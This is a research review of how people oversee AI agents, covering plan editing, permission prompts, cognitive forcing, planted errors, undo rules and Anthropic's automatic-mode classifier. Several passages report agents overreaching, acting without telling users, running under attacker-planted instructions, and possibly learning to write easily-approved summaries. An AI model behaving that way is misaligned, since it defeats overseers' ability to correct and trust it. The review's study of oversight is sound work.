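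By editing a plan, people can correct a misunderstanding before the agent spends half an hour on it. They can also add what they know. For example, an agent may reasonably plan to look for a laptop charger on Amazon when the user knows that only the manufacturer sells the official one. However, a plan can't show errors the agent will make later, such as the youth price it made up in the aquarium task.

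### What people change in a plan

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI, apparently in the same sessions that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues analysed for their first trace study. Participants often edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. Similarly, in a demonstration by Zhuang and colleagues, the user reviewed a plan for training an image-recognition program and added an instruction to save the work at regular intervals. Neither kind of edit means the plan contained an error.

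The agent didn't always follow the edited plan, and three participants were disappointed that it had ignored their changes. Ten tried to change something while the agent was running, with mixed success, and one complained that it "had a set idea of what it wanted to do". An ignored edit can be worse than no edit, because the person may think the problem is fixed and stop watching for it. Three participants also found it excessive that the agent asked them to approve a new plan when they had just requested the change. But reviewing the new plan is their best chance to find out whether the agent understood them.

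Mozannar and colleagues also used a language model to simulate the user and tested the agent on 162 questions. The agent answered 30.3% correctly on its own and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about each question, including a plan written by a person. With a simulated user that lacked this information but ran on a stronger model than the agent's, the score was 42.6%. The better-informed simulated user supplied the final answer itself in 18% of cases, so better plans can't explain the whole improvement. The result shows how much a well-informed helper can add, but the simulated user read everything it was given, and people reviewing a plan may not.

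### Six everyday tasks

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) tested plan editing in *Plan-Then-Execute*. They recruited 347 people online and analysed the results of the 248 who remained after exclusions, such as for failing an attention check. Each participant did six tasks with an agent in a simulated environment, with no real money moved or flights booked. Three of the agent's plans were flawed and three were correct. Participants earned a small bonus for every high-quality plan and every correct result.

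The researchers independently varied whether participants could edit the plan and whether they could step in while the agent carried it out, which gave four groups of 60 to 64 people. Half of the participants could rewrite, add, delete or split steps before the agent started, and the other half had to use the plan as it was. Those who could step in saw each action before it ran and could let it proceed, give the agent written feedback, or specify a different action themselves.

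| Task | Original plan | Agent alone | Could step in | Could edit plan | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Correct | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Correct | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
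| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The percentages are the share of participants whose task ended with the correct result. None of the differences between the averages was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show whether editing generally helps or hurts. The results for individual tasks are more informative.

In the currency task, the user wanted to buy euros and then sell dollars. The agent took exactly one action for each main step of its plan, and the plan put both transactions in the same main step, so the agent bought the euros and never sold the dollars. The fix was to split the step in two. People who couldn't edit the plan couldn't do this, because when they stepped in they could replace an action but not add one. The two zeros therefore result from how the researchers built the system and don't measure how carefully those people looked.

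The 10% and 13% are more informative, because these participants had a button for splitting steps and a tutorial had explained that each step should contain one action. Nearly nine in ten still ended up with the wrong result. They could have corrected the steps by editing them, but most either didn't notice the problem or didn't manage to fix it.

Editing made results worse in the alarm task, where the agent's plan was already correct. The agent succeeded 95% of the time without human involvement, but only 75% of the time when people could edit the plan but couldn't step in afterwards. He and colleagues don't report which edits caused the failures. The request was odd, since it moved Thursday's alarm from 7:30 a.m. to 8:00 p.m., and some people may have assumed the evening time was a mistake and changed it to the morning. Others may have removed a step that looked unnecessary. Across all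 the tasks, participants used the delete button 394 times, the add-step button 183 times and the split button 126 times.

A good plan isn't enough if the agent carries out a step badly, as it did with the trip to Japan. The plan correctly told the agent to select an itinerary, but the agent usually selected one that didn't match the request. Editing the plan couldn't fix that, but stepping in raised the success rate from 6% to 23% among people who couldn't edit the plan. Even so, more than three quarters of those who could have corrected the choice ended with the wrong trip.

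Plan editing seems to have worked better when people could also step in later. For people who could step in, being able to edit the plan raised average success by about nine percentage points on the three flawed plans and lowered it by about three on the three correct ones. For people who couldn't, it lowered average success by about three points on the flawed plans and ten on the correct ones. Perhaps people who watched each action could undo their own bad edits. But each average covers only three tasks, and the only significant effects of plan editing on individual tasks were the gain in the currency task and the loss in the alarm task.

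The experiment is also hard to use as evidence about approve-or-deny prompts, because participants could approve an action, comment on it or override it, and they used all three options. They specified their own action 445 times and gave feedback 254 times. A group that could only approve or reject might have done better or worse.

### Did editing help people judge the plan?

He and colleagues had expected people who edited plans to become more critical of them, as programmers do when they look for bugs. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to lead to the correct outcome. They counted trust as *calibrated* if a participant trusted a plan that the researchers rated as perfect, or distrusted one with any lower rating.

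In all four groups, about 50% of the judgments were calibrated, which is what coin tosses would achieve. People who couldn't edit distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the correct ones, so their d′ (the measure of how well people tell bad proposals from good ones) was about zero. Being able to edit didn't improve the overall score, and it lowered the score in the alarm task.

This measure is harsh, though, because people got no credit for trusting a flawed plan even if it worked. The flawed credit card plan worked 78% of the time when the agent worked alone, while the correct plan for the trip nearly always failed. When the researchers instead compared people's trust in the final result with whether the result was right, the scores were higher, at around 65%, but neither editing nor stepping in improved them.

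People who edited plans also found the work more mentally demanding and more frustrating, felt more time pressure and were less confident in the plans. One participant wrote that planning was very challenging and reported mostly leaving the plans alone because they "looked fine". The same person suggested running a plan as a test and then revising it, which the experiment didn't allow.

The success rates are out of date because the agent used GPT-3.5-turbo, which was already old when the study appeared and is far weaker than 2026 models. It failed in about a third of the cases where it had a perfect plan, usually because it got a detail wrong or couldn't produce a valid action. The flaw in the currency plan also depended on a rule that many other agents don't have.

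The harm to correct plans could matter more as agents improve, because when most plans are right, a reviewer has more chances to damage a plan than to fix one. The published figures may understate this harm, because He and colleagues excluded four participants who had each produced more than three low-quality plans. However, every task in the experiment had one correct answer chosen in advance. In ordinary use, a person may delete a step because she doesn't want it, and a researcher who compared her plan with a reference would wrongly record an error.

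### Correcting one step at a time

A person can avoid some of the difficulty of judging a whole plan by correcting the work as it proceeds. Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*, built an agent called Pista that lets people do this in Microsoft Excel. Pista pauses after it changes data or formulas or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows an explanation, the formula it used and the cells involved. If a formula fills 500 cells, the person can check the formula instead of 500 numbers.

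The person can then ask a question or type an instruction to change that one step, such as applying a formula only to certain orders. This is closer to directing a rewrite than to editing by hand. If later steps depend on the change, Pista recalculates them as a separate version and keeps the original. The researchers added this feature after testing an earlier prototype with eight people, five of whom had hesitated to correct anything because they couldn't predict what else would change.

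Sixteen people, mostly graduate students, then did one task with Pista and another with a plain version of the same agent. The plain version changed the spreadsheet without asking and wrote a summary afterwards. Each task had five requirements, such as combining prices from different sheets or removing duplicate entries.

| | Pista | Plain agent |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | 53% | 50% |
| Issues found per session | 2.12 | 1.75 |
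| Points in people's explanations of the agent's work | 4.38 | 2.94 |

The finished spreadsheets were about equally poor with either agent. The total number of issues identified was about 34 with Pista and 28 with the plain agent, counting both those that people noticed and those that the software flagged. Sabouri and colleagues report no significance test for this difference. They also planted no errors, so the number of problems to find is unknown. If the two agents made different numbers of mistakes, the catch rate could have been higher with either one.

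The evidence on understanding is better. After each task, participants explained aloud what the agent had done and why, and the researchers counted how often they mentioned a step, a reason, a formula, a specific cell or column, or a mistake. People gave fuller explanations with Pista, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.015). With the plain agent, they talked mainly about errors. But fuller explanations aren't necessarily more accurate, and some people may have been repeating what they had read, because Pista had just shown them the formulas with a description of each. Asking what would happen if a price changed would have been a harder test.

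Participants also trusted Pista more, and twelve of the 16 felt a stronger sense of ownership of the result. Sabouri and colleagues regard this trust as well founded because people developed it by checking the work, but the spreadsheets met only about half of the requirements with either agent, so people had little reason to trust one much more than the other. One participant who trusted Pista more "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking. Another went ahead because the steps matched their own intended approach. That match is a good reason to accept the approach, but it doesn't show that the agent carried out each step correctly.

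Sabouri and colleagues conclude that people need to take part in an agent's work, because reviewing the finished output is not enough. But people who take part may still not evaluate what they see. In interviews by Dissanayake and colleagues, one user of coding agents said that as long as the end goal is achieved, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving". In their experiment, people readily recognised faulty code when it caused a visible failure but often missed defects that didn't. Pista's pauses may help most when something on the screen looks wrong.

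The study can't show whether people benefited from being able to make corrections, because the plain agent never asked for permission. The pauses, the explanations or the visible formulas might have produced the same result. A third version with all of these, but only buttons to continue or stop, would have isolated the effect of editing.

### Why people reject so many plans

People using real agents seem to treat plans differently from permission prompts. According to Anthropic, users of Claude Code reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action. Anthropic offers this as evidence that people scrutinise other kinds of dialog more than permission prompts. That may be right, but Anthropic gives no reasons for the rejections and no breakdown by user or task, so other explanations are possible.

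The simplest explanation for the gap is that a plan contains more to object to. Suppose a person dislikes any given step 3% of the time, independently of the other steps. She would reject 39% of plans with 16 steps, even if she read each step no more carefully than she reads a permission prompt. Real plans vary in length and their steps aren't independent, but a large gap can arise without any extra attention.

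Plans are also rarer than permission prompts. A developer may see one plan at the start of a job and then dozens of prompts while the agent carries it out, so she has less opportunity to get used to plans. Plans are easier to read, too. A plan might say that the agent will move the customer records to a new database, while the prompt shows a long command full of abbreviations. People who have an agent write a plan first may also be more careful than other users, or may be doing harder work.

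Preferences probably matter too. There are many reasonable ways to organise a program, so a developer can dislike the agent's choice without thinking it wrong. She has much less reason to object to a command that lists the files in a folder. This fits the use of Magentic-UI, where people usually edited plans to add preferences.

People who reject a plan may only want one step changed, and rejecting it with a comment may be how they ask for that change. The 39% could therefore include many people who were happy with most of the plan. Rejecting a plan also has little downside because the agent hasn't done anything yet, whereas refusing a command halfway through can leave the work unfinished.

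Even if people read plans more closely, the figure doesn't show that they reject the right ones. Participants in He and colleagues' experiment were as likely to distrust a correct plan as a flawed one, and people who behaved like them could reject 39% of plans without catching errors any better than chance. To find out, Anthropic would have to plant flaws in some plans and compare their rejection rate with that of the others. It could also look at what people say after they reject a plan. A request for a different style would suggest a matter of preference, while a warning that the plan would delete live data would suggest that the person had caught a real flaw.

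### The missing comparison

Recent research on agents doesn't appear to include a published trial in which some people edit an agent's work and others approve or deny it, with the same planted errors in both groups. One may exist in another field, such as medicine, and several experiments come close to this comparison.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) describes a randomised experiment that compared permission prompts, automatic rules, and rules that people wrote themselves. People in the prompt group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions they were asked about (40.3%). None of the three groups could edit an action.

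In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as summarising a news article or tidying up meeting minutes. The researchers planted errors in the plans. One plan contained a wrong step, one left out an essential step and one included irrelevant steps, and the drafts had the same faults. Participants rated how ready the work was and wrote feedback on it, but could not change the plan directly. The groups differed only in whether they first had to answer questions about the plan, and which questions they answered.

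| Experiment | What people could do | Comparison | Errors known to researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | Approve or deny an action | Same choice with different information | Yes |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* | Approve or deny an action | Automatic and user-written rules | Yes |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Rate a plan and comment on it | Same task with different questions | Yes |
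| He and colleagues | Edit a plan, step in, or both | Agent working alone | Yes |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Correct single steps by instruction | Agent that acts without asking | No |

A catch rate for prompts from one of these experiments can't be reliably compared with a catch rate for editing from another, because the rates for prompts alone vary widely. People approved 40% of the bad actions in the experiment on permission policies and 55% with the plain prompt tested by Hossain and colleagues, while Anthropic's testers approved 86%. The three experiments used different people, tasks and kinds of bad action, and bad actions were much rarer in Anthropic's. The gap between the highest and lowest rates could easily be larger than any difference between editing and approving.

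A modest change to He and colleagues' design would let it answer the question. One group would see the same plans but could only accept or reject them. The researchers would also have to decide what follows a rejection. If the agent writes another plan, the result will depend partly on how well it revises, and if the person has to write one, it will depend partly on how well she plans. Both versions would be fair tests, but they would test different kinds of real product.

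The sample size needed is another obstacle. Suppose people catch 45% of errors with an approve-or-deny prompt and 55% when they can edit. A trial that gives each person one planted error would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. Researchers could recruit fewer people by planting several errors per person, but errors would then be more common than in daily work, and people would probably be quicker to suspect one.

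## What makes people check before they commit?

With either design, accepting a proposal takes less effort than checking it. Designers have tried to change this by making people think first, look at a particular detail or write down a reason. Most of these features work with both yes-or-no prompts and editable drafts. Researchers have tested some of them more directly than they have compared editing with approving.

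### Thinking before the answer appears

*Cognitive forcing* is a design feature that makes people think before they can accept a proposal. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a checklist or a "diagnostic time-out" interrupts a doctor who is about to settle on the obvious diagnosis. Cognitive forcing rests on the theory that people make most decisions by quick rules of thumb and reason carefully only when something prompts them to. Someone who has seen an AI give ten good answers may adopt the rule that it is usually right and stop judging each answer.

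*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an online experiment with 199 people. Participants saw photographs of meals and had to find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, then choose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI offered suggestions. In a quarter of the questions, it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrate and suggested replacing a different ingredient.

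Some participants saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away. In the forcing versions, they had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. Others worked without AI.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Found it when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
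| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people without AI still did far better on the same questions. Across all the questions, it made no real difference. The published averages imply that when the AI was right, people with cognitive forcing were right about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people who saw the suggestion at once. On those figures, forcing would reduce the total number of right answers if the AI were wrong less than about a fifth of the time, and most agents' proposals are wrong much less often than that. However, the five-point difference could be due to chance, and catching a bad suggestion may matter more than accepting a good one.

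Buçinca and colleagues also report that people liked the most effective designs least, but the evidence is indirect. Participants found the forcing versions more complex, but they didn't trust or like them significantly less. The claim is based mainly on correlations, in which people who liked or trusted a system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. The forcing versions didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment can't show whether deciding first works better than waiting.

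People who enjoy hard thinking seemed to benefit more. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised their share of completely right answers, including the best replacement, from 2% to 11%. Everyone else's share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the ingredient.

For the supplier email, the software could ask for the delivery date before it shows the draft. A person who looks up the date and types 24 May will probably notice that the draft gives 14 May. But she has done part of the agent's job herself, and the question doesn't help her notice that the budget is also wrong.

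Ghosh and colleagues applied cognitive forcing to a language model's plans. Before reviewing the draft, one group had to identify the plan's assumptions, another had to work out how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both. The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without making the work more mentally demanding. Asking both questions seemed no better and possibly worse. Participants found the what-if question more helpful, though, so a company that relied on its users' preferences would probably choose the less effective question.

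### Making people handle the detail

A person can also miss an error because she never looks at it. Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013), in *Your Attention Please*, tested ways to draw attention to the one line in a dialog that matters. They asked online workers to review some games, and one game's website seemed to need a software update from Microsoft. The installation dialog named the publisher as "Microsoft" for some workers and "Miicr0s0ft", with zeros in place of the letter o, for others.

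The last column of the table comes from the experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues changed the message in a dialog that people had dismissed many times. It shows how many pressed "No" the first time the new message told them to.

| Design | Installed from Microsoft | Installed from "Miicr0s0ft" | Noticed the changed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain dialog | 63% | 61% | 14% |
| Key line in yellow on black | 65% | 39% | 15% |
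| Moving highlight and a short wait | 60% | 31% | 59% |
| Sweep the mouse across the key line | 56% | 36% | 58% |
| Retype the key line | 60% | 32% | 74% |

With the plain dialog, people installed the fake update almost as often as the real one, so their d′ (how well they told good from bad) was only about 0.1. Making people retype the publisher's name raised d′ to about 0.7 and hardly reduced installations of the real update, so retyping helped people tell the two apart and didn't just make installation tedious. The sweeping design's advantage over the plain dialog was less certain in this first experiment.

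Yellow lettering worked well on people who had never seen it, but it was useless after many repetitions. Designs that made people wait or do something remained much more effective. This is evidence against judging a new approval screen by how people respond in its first week. But the repetitions took minutes rather than months, and people who found the required actions annoying may have tried "No" just to avoid them.

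Noticing a detail doesn't always change the decision. Of the 31 people who retyped the false name and installed the software anyway, 23 could identify the publisher afterwards. In earlier trials, people who had spotted the odd name often said they felt safe because they had antivirus software.

The designs also slow people down. People took a median of 37 seconds to complete their first mouse sweep. With practice this fell to under five seconds, but the sweep still added three or four seconds to each dialog. For a programmer who gets 100 prompts a day, that would add up to between five and seven minutes.

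Changing a warning's appearance burdens the user less. In *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw the same warning, and that it dropped less when the warning's look kept changing. The three-week app-store experiment confirmed the benefit outside the laboratory, though people still became less likely to refuse risky apps. A new colour or animation may draw people's attention back to the dialog, but it doesn't show them which line to read.

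Retyping directs her attention to a line, but the designer has to choose the right one. If the software made her retype the supplier's address, she would carefully confirm a detail that was already correct, and might then feel she had checked the email. Highlighting the code that programmers are likely to edit has the same weakness, because it helps only if someone can predict where the errors will be.

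### Writing down a reason

Doctors often prescribe antibiotics for respiratory infections that don't respond to them. In a trial that Meeker and colleagues published in 2016, some primary care clinicians had to type a justification into the patient's record when they prescribed antibiotics for such an infection. Others received emails comparing their rate of inappropriate prescribing with the rates of the clinicians who did it least.

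Both methods worked while they lasted. Medical Xpress (2017) gives the rates of inappropriate prescribing when the interventions ended and a year later:

| | At the end of the intervention | 12 months later |
|---|---|---|
| Required justification | 6.1% | 10.2% |
| Comparison with top performers | 4.8% | 6.3% |
| Control clinics | 14% | 12% |

Northwestern University's *Exploring Interventions to Reduce Antibiotic Overuse* (2017) reports an average effect of one unnecessary prescription prevented for every eight patients. The gaps in the table suggest a smaller effect, closer to one in 12, but these rates aren't adjusted for differences between the clinics.

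Once clinicians no longer had to justify their prescriptions, their advantage over the control clinics shrank from about eight percentage points to two. The effect of the comparison emails lasted longer. The researchers suggest that careful prescribing had become part of the professional self-image of clinicians who received the emails, whereas the justifications depended on a prompt in the software. A requirement to give reasons may therefore need to be permanent, and its effect could still fade if people learn to paste in the same sentence every time.

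An earlier pilot trial, *Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing*, found that requiring justifications had no significant effect on prescriptions for these infections. But all the clinicians had first completed an educational module, and the overall rate fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year. With so few inappropriate prescriptions left, any extra benefit would have been hard to detect.

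The antibiotic software required clinicians to explain the risky choice, whereas agent interfaces often require people to explain a refusal. A designer who copied the antibiotic trial would ask for a sentence of explanation before the agent sends a file outside the company, but not when the person stops it. For the supplier email, having to write why this supplier should receive this budget might lead her to open the attachment. She might also just write "they asked for it", which is true but unhelpful.

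### Blanks to fill and drafts that disappear

An editable draft can include gaps that the person has to fill from their own knowledge. Draft One, a product from Axon, uses a version of ChatGPT to write police reports from body camera audio. It leaves bracketed placeholders throughout the text where the officer should add information. The officer then signs a statement that she has reviewed the report and made the necessary edits, and copies the text into her department's system.

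The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that opposes police use of AI to write reports, examined public records and Axon's manuals and found that officers can delete the placeholders (EFF, 2025). The placeholders therefore prompt officers to add information but don't require it. Axon also told one police department about a software bug that, on at least three occasions, had let officers get around the safeguards against submitting unread reports.

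EFF's main complaint was that Draft One didn't keep its first draft or any later version, so the text disappeared when the officer closed the window. The logs showed that she had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what she had changed. An Axon product manager said, "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", adding that the company wanted to spare its customers and prosecutors "disclosure headaches". Another Axon employee compared this to a word processor, since nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report she types herself. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas Draft One's text comes from both a machine and an officer.

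California has since changed the rules through Senate Bill 524, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 October 2025, according to Police1's *Calif. passes transparency requirements for police use of generative AI report writing*. The resulting law, *Penal Code section 13663*, requires police agencies to keep the first AI-written draft for as long as they keep the official report. They must also keep a record of who used the AI and which footage it worked from. The report has to disclose the use of AI, and the officer must sign to confirm that she reviewed it and that the facts are correct. The law doesn't require a log of individual edits. The state Assembly had narrowed the bill's audit trail requirements, according to a California Legislature analysis (2025).

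Even without a log of edits, comparing the first draft with the final report can show whether a claim came from the software or the officer, which the officer's signature can't. Suppose a report states that a man made a threatening gesture. Draft One works only from audio, so it can't detect gestures. If the sentence is in the first draft, the software inferred or invented it and the officer left it in. If it appears only in the final report, the officer added it.

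A supervisor who also has the footage can measure how well officers review. She could take 50 reports, have someone compare each first draft with the recording, and count how many of the software's mistakes the officer corrected, which gives a catch rate from real work. She could also count the passages that were right in the draft and wrong in the final report. A log of approvals and denials allows a similar check on each proposal as a whole, but it doesn't show which part the reviewer noticed.

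### Planting errors on purpose

Checking old reports takes a lot of work, and serious mistakes may be too rare to measure. An organisation can plant known errors instead, as airports do when they add fictitious weapons to X-ray images. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) proposes doing this with agents, using planted items called "canaries". It suggests that a reviewer who misses one could be given a break, a different task or retraining.

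Planting bad proposals to measure how often a reviewer catches them can also raise her catch rate, because it makes bad proposals less rare. If one command in 2,000 is harmful and the software plants another in every 200, she sees bad commands about 11 times as often, and she might catch a smaller share of them without planting.

Measuring one person this way is slow. A reviewer who handles 100 prompts a day would see 20 planted commands in 40 working days. Catching 15 of them would give a measured catch rate of 75%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51% to 91%. Twenty planted commands are enough to identify someone who approves everything, but not to rank careful reviewers. A manager would also need to track how often the reviewer wrongly refuses commands.

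The planted error must also be harmless if the reviewer misses it. This is fairly simple with an approve-or-deny prompt, because the software can change the displayed text without changing the action, as Anthropic did. An editable draft is harder. If the software changes 24 May to 14 May as a test and the reviewer overlooks it, the software has to restore the right date before the email goes out. By then, the reviewer may have rewritten the sentence or changed another date to match the false one. In a police report, a planted error that survived could become false evidence.

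Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the results to judge staff. Reviewers who know that their jobs depend on catching planted errors may concentrate on recognising those and neglect other errors. Planted errors that resemble real ones and vary in kind would make this harder, but someone would have to keep creating new ones.

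### Keeping reviewers able to judge

All these features depend on the reviewer being able to recognise a mistake if she looks. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with agents gradually removes that ability: "Oversight degrades the overseer." They build on an irony of automation that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less prepared she is when it fails.

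They add that poor reviewing could make agents worse. If a developer treats approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that tired people approve. Reviewers would then have even less reason to look closely, and the next round of training would use their approvals too.

This argument draws on existing research, not a new experiment. Some of its evidence for lost skill is thin, such as developers' own accounts and early brain recordings of people writing essays with AI. The quiz on the Trio programming library is better evidence that AI can stop people learning something new, but it didn't test whether experts forget what they already know. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that assessing a document from a search is much easier than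 following an agent through many steps while it acts.

Their proposals cover the software and the workplace, and the evidence for them varies:

| Proposal | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Have people record their own answer first, or choose when to see the AI's | Tested by Buçinca and colleagues, but not with agents |
| Ask what an approval or a plan assumes | Ghosh and colleagues tested a similar question on AI plans |
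| Plant known errors | Tested in visual search tasks; Anthropic used one to measure refusals |
| Watch for shorter reviews or less disagreement | Based on earlier research; time is a poor measure of care |
| Watch whether people seek more information when the stakes rise | New and untested |
| Check whether an agent's style changes as its reviewers tire | New and untested |
| Schedule breaks, rotate staff and have people regularly work without AI | Based on research into other work; no test with agents in the paper |
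| Don't let people approve work they benefit from | Based on earlier research; no test with agents in the paper |

Breaks and rotation don't rely on reviewers noticing that they are tired. Mitchell and colleagues also want employers to drop targets that reward people for volume, since a reviewer with 200 emails to clear by five o'clock has a reason to skip any check she can.

Regular work without AI takes the most time, but it could reveal mistakes as well as keep people in practice. If the person who handles supplier emails wrote one in 20 herself before seeing the agent's version, she would keep up the habit of finding the right budget and looking up the date. Comparing the two emails afterwards would also show her what kinds of mistakes she and the agent each make.

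## When should a person be asked, and when not?

At the median times in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues (16.3 seconds for the plain prompt and 33.2 for the more informative consequence screen), a person who gets 200 prompts a day would spend about 54 minutes on plain prompts or 111 minutes on consequence screens. Few people will spend nearly two hours a day supervising software that is supposed to save them work, so a company that wants careful reviews has to ask for fewer of them.

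### Sorting actions by whether people can undo them

A system can ask for approval less often by not asking about actions that do little harm or are easy to reverse. In Claude Code's automatic mode, for example, Anthropic lets the agent edit files inside a project without any check, because programmers keep old versions of those files and can review the changes later.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests how much time this could save. Anthropic had its Claude model classify nearly a million tool calls by customers' agents, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer. If that share applied to the 200 actions above, a person would review one or two each day, which would take about a minute even with the slower screen. The estimate is rough, because Claude may have misjudged some calls and nearly half of them were for software engineering,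 where people can usually test work before they release it.

Reversibility can be hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, sorted 536 agent tools into five levels, from those that only read information to those whose effects nobody can undo. They count an action as fully reversible only if a complete record of the earlier state exists, the person can restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. An email to a supplier fails the last condition even if the sender can delete it. About a fifth of the tools were classed as impossible to undo. One of the two authors later rated 148 of the tools with an AI's help and agreed with the original level for only 75. He rated nearly all the others as harder to undo.

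Undoing an agent's change can also erase someone else's work. Waghmare and Sufi tested cases where another person edited a file after the agent had changed it. Restoring the saved copy removed both the agent's change and the other person's edits. Merging the versions preserved both when the edits were in separate paragraphs, but not when they overlapped.

An undo button also doesn't help someone who doesn't know the agent has acted. In one test in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026), four of 13 agents were 21 to 44 percentage points more likely to act when the action was reversible. In another, 11 of the 12 agents that went ahead told the user about it in at most half of the runs in which they did.

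*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a log with an undo button beside each reversible action. It also recommends *dry runs*, in which the agent simulates a plan and shows the expected changes before it makes any. For example, an agent about to rename 40 files could show all the new names in one list, and the person could correct two of them and approve the rest together. Drafts also reduce the number of prompts, since an agent can write an email without asking and needs to ask only before sending it.

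*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that designers should describe undo in terms of its consequences, because restoring a file on one computer doesn't recall a program that customers have already downloaded. It recommends a stronger check before actions from which recovery is impossible.

Asking a person less often can let more attacks through. Waghmare and Sufi replayed 2,158 recorded runs of an older Claude model to see when different rules would have paused it. Some runs contained instructions planted by an attacker, and the researchers could identify the harmful action in 29 of those runs.

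| When the software asks | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs | Harmful actions paused |
|---|---|---|
| Only before high-severity actions | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before anything that changes data | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| By reversibility level, and before data could leave after the agent has read some | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The high-severity rule would have cut the pauses by 43% compared with asking before every change, but it would have paused half as many harmful actions. The last rule paused all the harmful actions without reducing the number of prompts. Its advantage came entirely from treating web page visits as a possible way to leak data. The table counts only pauses, and a person could still have approved a harmful action after the pause.

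### When to interrupt a long task

Some tasks contain dozens of small steps, none dangerous on its own, but an early mistake can ruin the rest. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) worked out when an agent should pause to minimize the time the person loses. They based their model on how eight people dealt with agents' mistakes. Typically, a person looked at the result and, if it was wrong, went back through the steps to find the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while the agent redid everything from that point.

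Frequent checks waste time on correct work, while rare ones let a mistake spoil more steps. If the agent gets each step right with probability *p*, it gets *n* steps in a row right with probability *pⁿ*. If the first mistake is at step *m*, the person inspects *m* steps and the agent redoes *n* − *m* + 1. On average, finding and redoing the work therefore costs:

Σ *pᵐ⁻¹*(1 − *p*) × [*m* × inspection time + (*n* − *m* + 1) × redo time], summed over *m* = 1 to *n*

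Suppose an agent gets 91% of steps right, a check takes ten seconds, inspecting a past step takes three seconds, and redoing a step takes ten. If the agent takes 12 steps without a check, the person will spend an average of about 62 seconds inspecting and redoing steps, by the formula. Checking after every fourth step cuts this to about 31 seconds but adds 20 seconds for two extra checks, so it saves about 11 seconds. This example ignores new mistakes in the redone steps, which the full model includes. Zhou and colleagues' program works backwards from the end of the task to find the checks that take the least time overall.

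Forty-eight people then supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the times the model recommended and once with a single check at the end. The recommended checks reduced the average time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people preferred them. These checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early, but made tasks 4.5% slower when it came late. Six of every seven trials contained a mistake, which favoured extra checks.

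More reliable agents need fewer interruptions under this model. For a 16-step task, it recommends checking almost every step if the agent gets 70% of steps right, but only once, at the end, if it gets 99% right. Checking at the end makes sense for a shopping cart, which the person can correct before paying. But the model only accounts for time, so a very reliable agent might not be checked until after it had emailed the wrong budget. Zhou and colleagues leave mandatory checks before high-stakes actions to future work. The model also assumes that people who check will recognise a mistake, but they often don't.

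### Letting software do the checking

Automated review replaces most prompts with a *classifier*, software that decides whether to allow or block each action. In the experiment where testers refused only 13.6% of dangerous commands, Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't fall as sessions got longer. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers refused only six that it allowed. Together, they would have stopped 89.6%, so the testers would have added almost nothing to the classifier.

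The classifier first applies a quick filter that errs toward blocking, then checks anything flagged more carefully. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to allow an action. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer method. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the person.

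In an earlier test on work by its own staff, Anthropic found that the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases where an agent went beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%.

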